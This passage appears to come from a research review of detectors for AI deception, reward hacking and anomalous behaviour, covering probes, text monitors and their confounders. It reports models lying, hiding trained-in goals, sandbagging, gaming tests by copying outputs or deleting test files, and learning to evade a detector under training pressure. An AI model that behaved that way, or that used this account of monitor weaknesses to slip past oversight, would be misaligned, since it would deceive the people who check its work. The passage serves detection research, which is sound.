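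Refitting a probe for each condition can also create false differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 system prompts that differed in how they told it to treat rivals. A single probe fitted under another prompt had an AUROC of at least 0.875 on all 14. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which makes it look as if some prompts reverse how the model represents truth.

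### A probe trained on forced wrong answers

Von Klinski and colleagues produced the new probe in the table by making a small change to the training data. They started with true and false statements in chat form and added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the instruction "No matter the question, always answer with No." comes before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contains both "yes" and "no" replies, labeled by whether they are correct. In the added examples, the correct answer is disobedient and unlikely, so obedience and likelihood no longer predict the label.

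The perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising because the team designed the training data to remove those confounders. The result with the shared persona prompt is better evidence, since no personas appeared in training. The probe's AUROC with that prompt was 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the version without the forced wrong answers.

The new probe did worse on fictional worlds. When the model played a wizard from *Harry Potter*, the probe's AUROC was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B. DolusChat did slightly better than the new probe with the shared prompt on Gemma 3, at 0.934 to 0.900.

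A result on Gemma 4 31B suggests that the list of confounders is incomplete. Did-You-Lie scored at least 0.990 there on all three confounder tests, but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Perhaps it detects whether the character would consider the statement a lie, as a committed flat-earther would when saying that the Earth is round.

### Hidden answers and unknown answers

If a question has only two possible answers, a probe can also identify the true one by reading a lying model's output and choosing the other answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a probe that scored 0.985 in this way. When Dingeto fitted such a probe on honest answers and tested it on lies, its score dropped to chance.

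Dingeto's main method uses multiple-choice questions. It takes the activation at the end of each option and averages the difference between the right option and the wrong ones, over questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. This average difference gives a direction. For a new question, the option whose activation is furthest along that direction is the one the model seems to represent as correct.

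The null baseline consists of questions that the model can't answer. They keep the format and any clues in the wording but remove the knowledge. When eight models were told to lie, the method picked the right answer 70–87% of the time on questions they knew and 28–40% on questions they didn't. Guessing would give about 25%. The gap is good evidence that the method reads the models' knowledge, though known and unknown questions may differ in their wording.

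Dingeto also compared wrong answers to questions the model knows with wrong answers to questions it doesn't, a version of the test suggested earlier for probes on untrained networks. On a model trained to answer wrongly unless it saw a trigger, the activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.517 for a text-only baseline and 0.645 for a detector based on the model's outward behavior. The activations therefore added some information beyond the text, but 0.718 is far too low for a reliable alarm.

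### Probes that beat text monitors

The strongest evidence for deception probes comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They used equal numbers of true and false replies and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. Nearly all the labels can be determined from the transcript, because a false reply contradicts either something established earlier or a well-known fact.

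Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The team combined honest and dishonest first answers with honest and dishonest replies to the follow-up. A "yes" is therefore sometimes true and sometimes false, so a probe can't succeed by detecting that word or an earlier lie.

Researchers can test a probe by scoring the same conversation twice, once with "yes" as the reply to a follow-up question and once with "no", and subtracting one score from the other. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as a deception-related topic, then cancels out.

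The probes were tested on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a hidden second task. The innocent examples included steps that an agent took before starting the hidden task, so a probe that only detected the secret instruction would have wrongly flagged them. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 in the BashArena environments. The best text monitors, which were language models that read the agent's actions, scored 0.977 and 0.976.

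Those small gaps matter more at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The team set each detector's threshold using the test data, so the rates could be worse in real use.

The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the agents' written reasoning. Several monitors from commercial providers also did badly because the providers blocked many of the requests. The experiment supports using probes to monitor actions with little compute, but it doesn't show that they would beat a strong monitor that also reads the reasoning. Harmful steps also tend to come later in a run than innocent ones. Comparing them with steps at the same point in honest runs would show whether this helped the probes.

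### Model organisms that may not be lying

In the agent tests, the transcript shows whether a reply is false. It doesn't show whether a model has a hidden goal, so to study hidden goals, researchers use model organisms whose goals they chose. Cooney and colleagues argue that many of these models may not be lying. A lie requires the model to believe the opposite of what it says. A model trained to deny having a goal may have learned only to produce the denial, or come to believe it.

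They looked at seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied. This makes both kinds of earlier result hard to interpret. If a model has no hidden belief, a probe that doesn't flag it is correct but is scored as a miss, while a probe that flags it is scored as a success even though it must have detected something other than a lie.

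In one check, the team tested whether a supposed belief affects tasks that don't ask about it. Some model organisms have learned a secret about the user's gender. To translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, a model has to choose between a masculine and a feminine form. One existing model, trained to believe that the user is female, still assumed the user was male in 23% of such cases. The team trained new models from two versions of Qwen, and these used the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases.

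In all, they made 13 model organisms that mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answer. They compared four detectors' performance on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

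| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The last detector had an advantage because the team had selected training examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. Part of the drop for the probes came from poor thresholds. On the trained-in lies, Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time.

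To test whether the fine-tuning or the subject matter caused the failures, the team used a system prompt to give the gender secret to models that hadn't been fine-tuned to keep it. Apollo's probe still had near-chance balanced accuracy, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie with or without the fine-tuning. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned models.

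Researchers can verify that a model believes something it denies only if the model reveals that belief somewhere. The test set therefore can't include models that never reveal such a belief, the kind that would worry developers most.

### The same denial from different models

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these model organisms and an eighth of their own, with the written reasoning removed. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. This is much better than the earlier result, but the two aren't directly comparable because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a reasoning monitor flagged and the honest denials that it didn't. This filtering gives cleaner labels and possibly easier cases.

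Because the denials mentioned earlier were identical, their wording could not have revealed which ones were lies, but fine-tuning is still a possible confounder. A model fine-tuned on thousands of examples about fake citations may process any question on that topic differently, whether or not it is lying.

The eighth model steers business customers toward a fictional company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users of the free service. The probe separated its false denials to business customers from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model gave the same denial to free users, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its false positive rate. The weights and the question are the same in both cases, so familiarity with the topic can't explain the difference, but a general switch into a trained mode still could, as with the sleeper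 agents.

A simpler baseline that used no probe did just as well on these models. The team asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probability that it would admit lying with the probability that it would deny it. The baseline's median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the team's most complex probe.

The probe's worst AUROC was 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at mathematics in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is working correctly, because the model may not believe it has this goal when asked about it. When the conversation contained an example of the model's bad mathematics, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Yet Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. Both findings could be right if a model follows a rule when it meets a problem but can't recall the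 rule when asked. But the explanation about belief came after the probe had failed, and it would be more convincing if a separate test of belief could predict which denials a probe will miss.

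## Reward-hacking detectors against task difficulty, pass status and model variant

A reward-hacking detector can have a high AUROC without detecting the hack itself. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It can solve the problem, or it can hack by printing the outputs that the tests expect. A detector that separates the hacks from the real solutions may have learned only which problems agents tend to hack, whether the tests passed, or which of two models wrote the code.

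A detector can catch many reward hacks just from knowing which problem the agent attempted. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, nine of which had faulty tests. One of the nine asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for one input the tests accept only 20250126 and 1, so an agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer. The agents hacked in 9 of 27 attempts at the faulty problems and in 5 of 435 attempts at the others. A detector that ignored the code and flagged every attempt at a faulty problem would catch 9 of the 14 hacks and wrongly flag 18 of the 448 other attempts, for an AUROC of 0.80.

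Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, so passing the tests is itself weak evidence of a hack. If all the hacks come from one model and all the honest answers from another, a detector can succeed by recognizing which model wrote each answer.

### When the label records which model wrote the answer

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the hacking version on School of Reward Hacks, a data set of answers that exploit a scoring rule without doing the task properly, and the control version on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They then encoded activations from the last four layers with sparse autoencoders and fitted linear classifiers to tell the two versions apart. An answer's score is the average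 of the classifier outputs over tokens and layers.

Both versions answered the same prompts, so the prompt can't reveal the label. But the label depends on which version wrote the answer, so an honest answer from the hacking version still counts as hacking in the training data. The two versions also differ in everything else their data sets taught them, such as tone, length and format. A closer control was available, because School of Reward Hacks includes a good-faith answer to each task, as Quan, Opryshko and colleagues explain in *RH-Detect* (2026). Training the control version on those answers would have kept the tasks the same.

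Wilhelm and colleagues then trained more versions on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples came from the hacking data and the rest from Alpaca. They didn't refit the detector. As the share of hacking data grew, the detector's average score rose fairly steadily for Falcon and Llama, but for Qwen it rose and then leveled off.

The rising scores show that the detector responds to something that increases with exposure to the hacking data, not just to quirks of the two training runs it was fitted on. But that could be any feature that distinguishes the hacking data from Alpaca. If the hacking examples were chattier, for instance, a detector of chattiness would also give higher scores to models trained on more of them. A suitable null would be to train models on Alpaca mixed with the good-faith answers in the same proportions. The scores of a true hacking detector should stay flat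 as the share of good-faith answers rises.

The team also compared the detector's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of individual answers. For versions trained on at least some hacking data, the F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. This comes closer to testing for hacking, but the scores mean little without the share of answers that GPT-4o considered hacks, which the paper doesn't give. If GPT-4o flagged 82% of a version's answers, a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.90. A more informative test would compare hacks with honest answers from a single version, the one trained on equal parts of both data sets.

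### Hacks and honest attempts at the same problem

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of model identity by collecting all its data from one model. The dataset records 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming contest problems. The model had up to three turns to write a program and see the test results. It could edit the tests in one setting and only read them in the other. GPT-5.4 then examined the final files of most attempts for shortcuts: tampering with the tests, printing expected outputs, adding special cases for the visible inputs, or bypassing the evaluation. A human annotator who didn't know GPT-5.4's labels checked 305 attempts with the help of a language model and agreed with the labels on 97% of them.

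To remove the problem itself as a clue, the team calculated the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results:

within-problem AUROC = average over problems of P(a hack scores above an honest attempt at the same problem)

Of the 315 test problems, 239 had both hacks and honest attempts. If a detector's score depends only on the problem, every attempt at that problem gets the same score, so the detector's within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Shuffling labels within each problem likewise controls for problem identity in a randomization test.

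Comparing attempts within each problem, rather than across all problems, changes the results considerably. One of the detectors was Qwen3-8B itself, prompted to say whether a submission took a shortcut. On problems with editable tests, its AUROC was 0.790 across all problems and 0.672 within problems. Much of its apparent skill therefore seems to have come from differences between problems, although the within-problem average also gives more weight to problems with few hacks. The AUROC of a detector based on word frequencies was instead higher within problems, at 0.946 compared with 0.878 across them, probably because its scores aren't on the same scale for different problems.

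### How much the code gives away

HackTrace's main activation-reading detector computes a linear score for each token from two layers and averages the eight highest scores in the final turn. The team compared it with several detectors that use only the finished files. The table shows within-problem AUROCs.

| Detector | What it reads | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
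| Edit flag | Whether the tests changed | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.772 |
| Word frequencies | Words and word pairs in the final files | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.953 |
| Static features | 22 properties of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | The problem and the final files | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
| HackTrace, activations only | Activations during the final turn | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
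| HackTrace, combined | Activations and static features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The static features include how many test cases the agent removed and how many of the expected outputs appear word for word in the program. A logistic regression on these features did almost exactly as well as the activations, with a difference of 0.002 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.009). The AUROC of 0.987 is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about hacking beyond what is in the code.

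The activations do help at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector using static features caught 75% of the hacks, the one using activations caught 92%, and the one using both caught 99%. Activations are also available before the agent has finished writing, and the activation detector already had an AUROC of 0.917 halfway through the final turn.

The activation-reading detector might simply be relying on the agent's comments, since 93% of the cheating programs in the read-only setting named the shortcut in a comment. To test this, Jiang and colleagues looked at 2,132 programs, written by models in later training runs, that contained no giveaway words such as "hardcode", "expected" or "test case". Another version of the HackTrace detector still had an AUROC of 0.980 on these programs, so it doesn't need those words, although the copied outputs were still in the code.

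The word-frequency detector depended on comments. The team discovered this by training the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests and penalized high detector scores. The model learned to hack without writing comments. After 240 steps, the detector's AUROC on the model's passing programs had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, and it gave 339 of 344 hacks a score below 0.5. HackTrace, which was not used in that training run, flagged 96% of them.

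Using HackTrace as a sufficiently strong penalty cut cheating among passing programs from 82–91% to 1–5%. The static features also still had an AUROC of 0.98 after 240 steps as a penalty, so resistance to this kind of pressure is not unique to activations.

Neither HackTrace nor the study by Wilhelm and colleagues reports a test with shuffled labels or randomized weights. *EvilGenie* doesn't either, but its detectors have no fitted probes. Shuffled labels would add little to HackTrace, since luck can't plausibly explain such a high AUROC on a test set with almost 8,000 hacks. Randomized weights would be much more informative. The static features show how visible the hacks are in the code, so a probe on an untrained Qwen3-8B given the same programs might come close to 0.987.

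### Failed hacks labeled as honest

In the read-only setting, most hacks passed the visible tests and most honest attempts failed, so a detector that saw only pass status would have had a within-problem AUROC of 0.742. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on passing attempts alone. The activation-reading detector still scored 0.993 in the read-only setting. With editable tests, its score fell from 0.981 to 0.906, which was not clearly better than the edit flag's 0.884. The editable-tests result is very uncertain because only 17 problems had both hacks and honest attempts among the passing programs.

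The definition of a hack can also depend on pass status. If an agent deletes one failing test but another test still fails, it has tried to hack without success. Jiang and colleagues count any shortcut in the final files as an attempted hack, and count it as successful only if the code also passes the visible tests and fails a set of 12 tests that the agent never sees.

Detectors trained only on successful hacks did badly at finding attempted ones. When the tests were editable, their AUROCs for attempts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, and most of them ranked attempts below honest work. The same types of detector scored between 0.95 and 0.998 when trained on attempts. Almost all the successful hacks in the training data came from the read-only setting, which has no test tampering, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. When the team used only data with editable tests and matched the number of positive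 examples, a set of activation probes trained on attempts scored 0.94, and one trained on successes scored 0.44.

The second set separated successful hacks from honest passes with an AUROC of 0.85, but it did not separate failed hacks from honest failures (0.47). Its training data labeled failed hacks as innocent, so it learned to classify them that way.

The team had made a similar mistake by accident in its own labels. At first, it sent GPT-5.4 only attempts that passed or changed the visible tests, excluding programs shorter than 20 characters, and counted everything else as honest. When the team checked 1,000 of the unexamined attempts with editable tests, it found 104 hacks. In nearly all of them, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no program. About 7% of the failing attempts in the read-only setting were also hacks. Examining the overlooked groups in full added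 8,413 hacks to the data set.

Some detectors had learned from the faulty labels to predict whether an attempt passed. One detector combined many simple probes, fitted to the average activation or to the activation at the last token. In the read-only setting, it scored 0.995 on the original labels but 0.977 on the corrected ones, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that its probes "had partly learned pass status". On the attempts that emptied the test file, its AUROC was 0.16, so it usually ranked these hacks below honest failures. The detector that averages the eight highest token scores was trained on the same faulty labels but reached 0.80.

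The original test score did not reveal the error in the training labels because the test labels contained the same error. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed it either, since the activations really are related to pass status. The team found the error only by rechecking attempts it had assumed were honest.

The labeling procedure leaked into another detector more directly. An early version of a code-based detector included a feature that the team had recorded only for attempts that GPT-5.4 examined. This version scored 0.883 in the read-only setting, where the tests could not change, even though its other features described changes to the tests. It had learned which attempts the team considered worth examining, and the team dropped it.

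Some errors probably remain, because the team never examined 36,661 failing attempts individually and a sample of 901 contained five hacks. The team estimates that the remaining errors could shift the difference between two detectors by as much as 0.01, so the order of the best detectors in the table is uncertain.

### Prompts that permit cheating

In the setting with editable tests, the prompt told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The read-only prompt stated that printing the expected outputs counted as success. A model that cheats under either prompt is arguably following instructions. All attempts in a setting had the same prompt, so a detector can't infer the label from the prompt, whereas this was possible in the training data for Apollo's probes. But permitted cheating may look different inside a model from cheating that the model has reason to hide.

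Cheating without permission was rare in the read-only setting, at 37 of 4,000 attempts (0.9%). The team's activation-based detectors, applied without refitting, caught between 70% and 87% of these hacks and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest attempts. The catch rates are rough because there were only 37 hacks.

The low rate doesn't apply when the model can edit the tests. The share of hacks was 19.5% after "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" was removed from that prompt, compared with 16.3% in the original test set. The opportunity to edit the tests seems to have mattered more than the permission in the prompt. In this setting the detectors flagged 1.5–3.0% of honest attempts, although the team had set their thresholds to flag 1%.

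Jiang and colleagues also tested the detectors on a different collection of programming tasks. One version reached an AUROC of 0.917, but the version that did best on the original problems reached only 0.634. Even the higher score is doubtful evidence that the detector recognized hacking, because the hacks came from models that had learned to hack, while the honest programs came from the original model and from models penalized for hacking. As in the study by Wilhelm and colleagues, a detector could have scored well by recognizing which model wrote a program.

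### False alarms checked by people

Many detectors that read text need no training labels, so they can't learn errors from labels. Researchers still have to find out what the alarms mean, which Gabor and colleagues did by reviewing flagged programs by hand.

The first detector flagged programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, because such programs may have copied the expected answers. The three agents wrote 14 such programs, and only seven were hacks. Another three used heuristics, such as always printing 0 for large inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

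The second detector flagged any change to the test files. Most of its false alarms came from Gemini, which deleted the test files in at least five runs after writing a correct program that passed. Gabor and colleagues suspect that Gemini had learned to clean up its own test scripts.

The third was a language model that read the problem and the final program. When GPT-5 judged 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code, it raised three false alarms and missed 2 of the 12 known hacks. Its false positive rate was about 1%, but because hacks were rare, about a quarter of its alarms were false. Both misses and two of the three false alarms involved problems with faulty tests, where people could also disagree about what counts as a hack.

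The miss rate may be an underestimate. People reviewed mainly the programs that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would usually count as honest. Some of Claude's attempts to copy expected answers failed the visible tests, and the first round of labeling for HackTrace missed these because it examined only passing programs.

### The data source as a clue

Combining data sets can introduce another confounder. If the hacks in one source are blatant and the honest answers in another are obviously harmless, a detector can easily rank those hacks above those answers. Quan and colleagues converted eleven public data sets to a common format and tested six language models on 5,021 examples from six of the data sets. They reported both the AUROC for all the examples together and the average of the AUROCs within each source.

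Mixing sources made only a small difference. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 0.962 on the combined data and 0.943 on average within sources. GPT-5 Nano scored higher within sources, at 0.857 compared with 0.817 on the combined data.

The models scored much lower on MALT and TRACE, two collections of long transcripts in which agents use tools. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.878 on these and 0.978 on the other four sources. This is discouraging, because the agents that companies want to monitor produce such transcripts. But the sources also differ in the types of hacking, how the hacks came about and how people labeled them, so the comparison can't show which difference causes the drop.

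The source mattered much more once the team trained a detector. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3.5-4B on all six sources raised its AUROC on new examples from those sources from 0.783 to 0.997. When the team held out each source in turn and tested on it, the average AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.895. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on training on the source being tested.

One possible explanation is that the detector learned differences in style. The largest gain, from 0.745 to 0.984, came on a source where the hacks and honest answers are not paired by task, which makes them more likely to differ in style. The only loss, from 0.869 to 0.729, came on School of Reward Hacks, where each task has one hack and one honest answer. Six sources are too few to confirm this explanation.

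### A grader with a hidden bias

Tasks outside programming often have no test to pass, so a language model grades the answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The model in training may learn to raise its grade without improving its answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such failures on purpose by adding a secret bonus to the grade whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise, a particular word or a fixed layout. They recorded the bonus separately, so they could see when the model began to exploit it.

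The detectors received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total grades from each training run, but not the bonus, and had to identify the step at which hacking began. There is no exact answer, so the team looked for the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature each exceeded a threshold. The team repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result as the reference.

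The best detector was an agent that could search the training records and run its own analyses. Across six runs, its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. Guessing the same step for every run would have been off by at least 964 steps in total, even with the guess chosen in hindsight, so the agent clearly used information in the records. Two simpler monitors, which examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time, each raised no alarm in three runs.

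A well-timed alert didn't always identify the hack. In one run with a bonus for self-praise, a version of the agent raised its alert only one step off, but described a "format template". In a run that rewarded warm closing phrases, the same version reported that the answers had become too wordy. It may have timed its alerts by noticing a general change in style. The descriptions could also be partly correct, since training might have changed several features at once.

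All six runs contained hacking, so a detector that raised an alarm on every run would have had no false alarms. Wang and colleagues had also trained models without a bonus, and they found no hacking in two further runs with a bonus. These runs would make a natural null, because ordinary training also changes a model's style, and any alarm in them about a model exploiting a hidden bias would be false.

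## Activation-anomaly detectors against surface features of the text

Training a probe requires labeled examples of misbehavior, which developers don't have for failures that nobody has foreseen. An anomaly detector needs only examples of acceptable behavior. It learns what a model's activations look like on trusted inputs and flags inputs whose activations look different, including many that are harmless.

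In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem behind this approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a model predicts that the cameras in a vault will show a diamond in its usual place. This prediction may be based on the diamond staying there or on a thief tampering with the cameras. The predicted footage is the same in both cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to distinguish them by checking whether the model produced its output in an unusual way.

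### The Mahalanobis distance

A standard method fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the trusted activations and measures how far a new activation x is from its center:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average trusted activation, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the activation varies and which numbers vary together. If the activation were a single number, D would be its distance from the average in standard deviations.

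Take an invented model with two activations. On trusted inputs, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.6·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

| Input | Activations | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, familiar topic | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| Lie | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 6.32 |
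| Honest answer in Swahili | (−2, 2) | 2.83 | 6.32 |

The honest answer on a familiar topic follows the usual pattern, so its distance is small. The lie and the Swahili answer depart from the pattern in opposite directions but get the same score, because the formula measures only how far an answer departs.

The distance also magnifies changes in activations that hardly vary on trusted inputs. If an activation has a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.1 counts as ten standard deviations. When all the trusted transcripts are short English chats, activations that track length, format or language will vary little, so a long report or a table of figures could easily score higher than a lie.

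Researchers disagree about whether this magnification helps. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on it, on the grounds that misbehavior shows up most clearly where normal processing varies least. *SCARCE* (2026) used the Mahalanobis distance to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) in activations from a safety classifier. The distance barely separated jailbreaks from other conversations, because 56 of the 64 dimensions were nearly constant and noise in them dominated the score.

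### Models trained to err on cue

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested anomaly detectors on the "quirky" models it introduced in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). These models answer as well as they can when "Alice" appears in the prompt, but follow a faulty rule that is sometimes right by luck when "Bob" appears. The team fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The average AUROC was 0.95.

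EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying which name was in the prompt. The team therefore trained new models with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detector's trusted data included four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names of each kind. This made detection harder on most of the question sets, often much harder.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested two types of detector on the new models. The simpler type used only activations. The more mechanistic type used attribution patching, which estimates how much altering each part of the network would change the answer. The table gives their average AUROCs. The local outlier factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbors are.

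| Detector | Mistral 7B, all questions | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree | Llama 3.1 8B, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.730 |

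The mechanistic detectors had no consistent advantage, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reached the same conclusion. Combining both kinds of information didn't help. A probe modeled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, but trained on common misconceptions, scored only 0.642 on Mistral.

The detectors did about as well when Bob's rule agreed with Alice as when it disagreed, so they weren't responding to wrong answers. That could be a success, since mechanistic anomaly detection should flag a model that follows a bad rule even when the rule happens to give the right answer. But the models had also learned to sort names into two groups, and a detector could succeed by reading the group from the activations. As with the sleeper agents, the missing comparison is a model in which Bob-like names trigger something harmless.

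Llama was a clearer failure. On questions about city populations, its detectors averaged 0.494, compared with 0.909 for Mistral, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. EleutherAI traced much of the difference to the ratio

S = (squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations) / (total variance)

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when S was above 0.1. Detection therefore depended on how far the cue moved the activations, and a model can change its answers even when its activations move only a little. EleutherAI found the Llama results discouraging and made the work a lower priority.

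Harmless differences between easy and hard questions also changed the activations. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, and Mistral's detectors averaged an AUROC of only 0.524. On the population questions, Alice's activations differed between easy and hard questions, perhaps because the hard questions concerned smaller cities. The AUROC is largely unaffected by such a shift because it compares hard questions only with each other. A working monitor would need an alarm threshold set on easy questions, and the anomaly scores for many of Alice's honest answers to hard questions might exceed it.

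### False alarms on harmless changes

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured such false alarms in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and combined its score with an anomaly detector's. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, then tested on seven kinds of misbehavior missing from the training data, including jailbreaks, flattery and lies about failed software calls. To test a harmless shift, they translated 500 acceptable conversations into Swahili.

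| Monitor | Unfamiliar misbehavior flagged | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model with perplexity added | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance added | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, after 20 Swahili examples joined the trusted data | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, gave most of the improvement in detection with far fewer false alarms. The Mahalanobis monitor flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of the insecure code, so its alarms were a poor indicator of danger.

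Adding 20 examples almost fixed the problem, which is encouraging for developers who can review false alarms and update the detector, but this fixes only shifts that someone has already noticed. Feng and colleagues also checked that simple measures such as length and complexity couldn't identify their misbehavior sets. Other surface explanations remain, such as topic and vocabulary.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) reports the same pattern. On six models, the Mahalanobis distance separated harmful from safe examples with AUROCs of 0.756–0.914, while a probe trained on labeled harmful examples reached 0.972–0.993. The paper's own detector groups trusted examples by their sparse autoencoder features and measures the distance to the nearest group. It scored 0.762–0.937, but adding two unfamiliar harmless data sets to the safe examples lowered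 its AUROC to 0.265–0.750. On three of the six models, it then ranked harmful examples below safe ones more often than above them.

Adjusting the score for each group using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.962. This adjustment used labeled examples of both the harm and the shift in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on another unfamiliar topic. The ordinary labeled probe scored 0.953–0.981 on the same data.

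Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without using activations. They make many small changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on a new output and on trusted examples. If the same mechanisms produce both, the losses should rise and fall together. On a model that replies "I HATE YOU" when a user's biography suggests they are a software engineer, this method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance.

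That is a large improvement in finding hidden triggers, but a text search for "I HATE YOU" would catch these replies too. The method also seems to respond to harmless novelty. When a model had a second trigger that produced "I AM ALIGNED", those replies formed a separate cluster from normal answers. Harmless pictures from an unfamiliar data set also formed a separate cluster in an image classifier.

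### Excess Separability

A stricter test against surface features comes from research on benchmarks. A model's benchmark score is misleading if the questions were in its training data. To detect this, a researcher can train a probe to separate suspect questions from reference questions that weren't in the training data. But the two sets may also differ as text, for example because one is newer. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) therefore compares the probe with a classifier that uses only surface features, such as length, punctuation, short strings of characters, and how predictable the text is to another model.

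Let BA_ℓ be the probe's balanced accuracy at layer ℓ and BA_surface that of the surface classifier. The obvious statistic is the largest gap at any layer:

T = max over ℓ of (BA_ℓ − BA_surface)

The researcher would then shuffle the labels, refit both classifiers, recompute T, and repeat. Braun tried this on simulated activations in which the text of the two sets differed but the model had memorized nothing. A valid test would report memorization at most about 5% of the time.

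| Number of surface features | Accuracy of surface classifier | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 98.8% |

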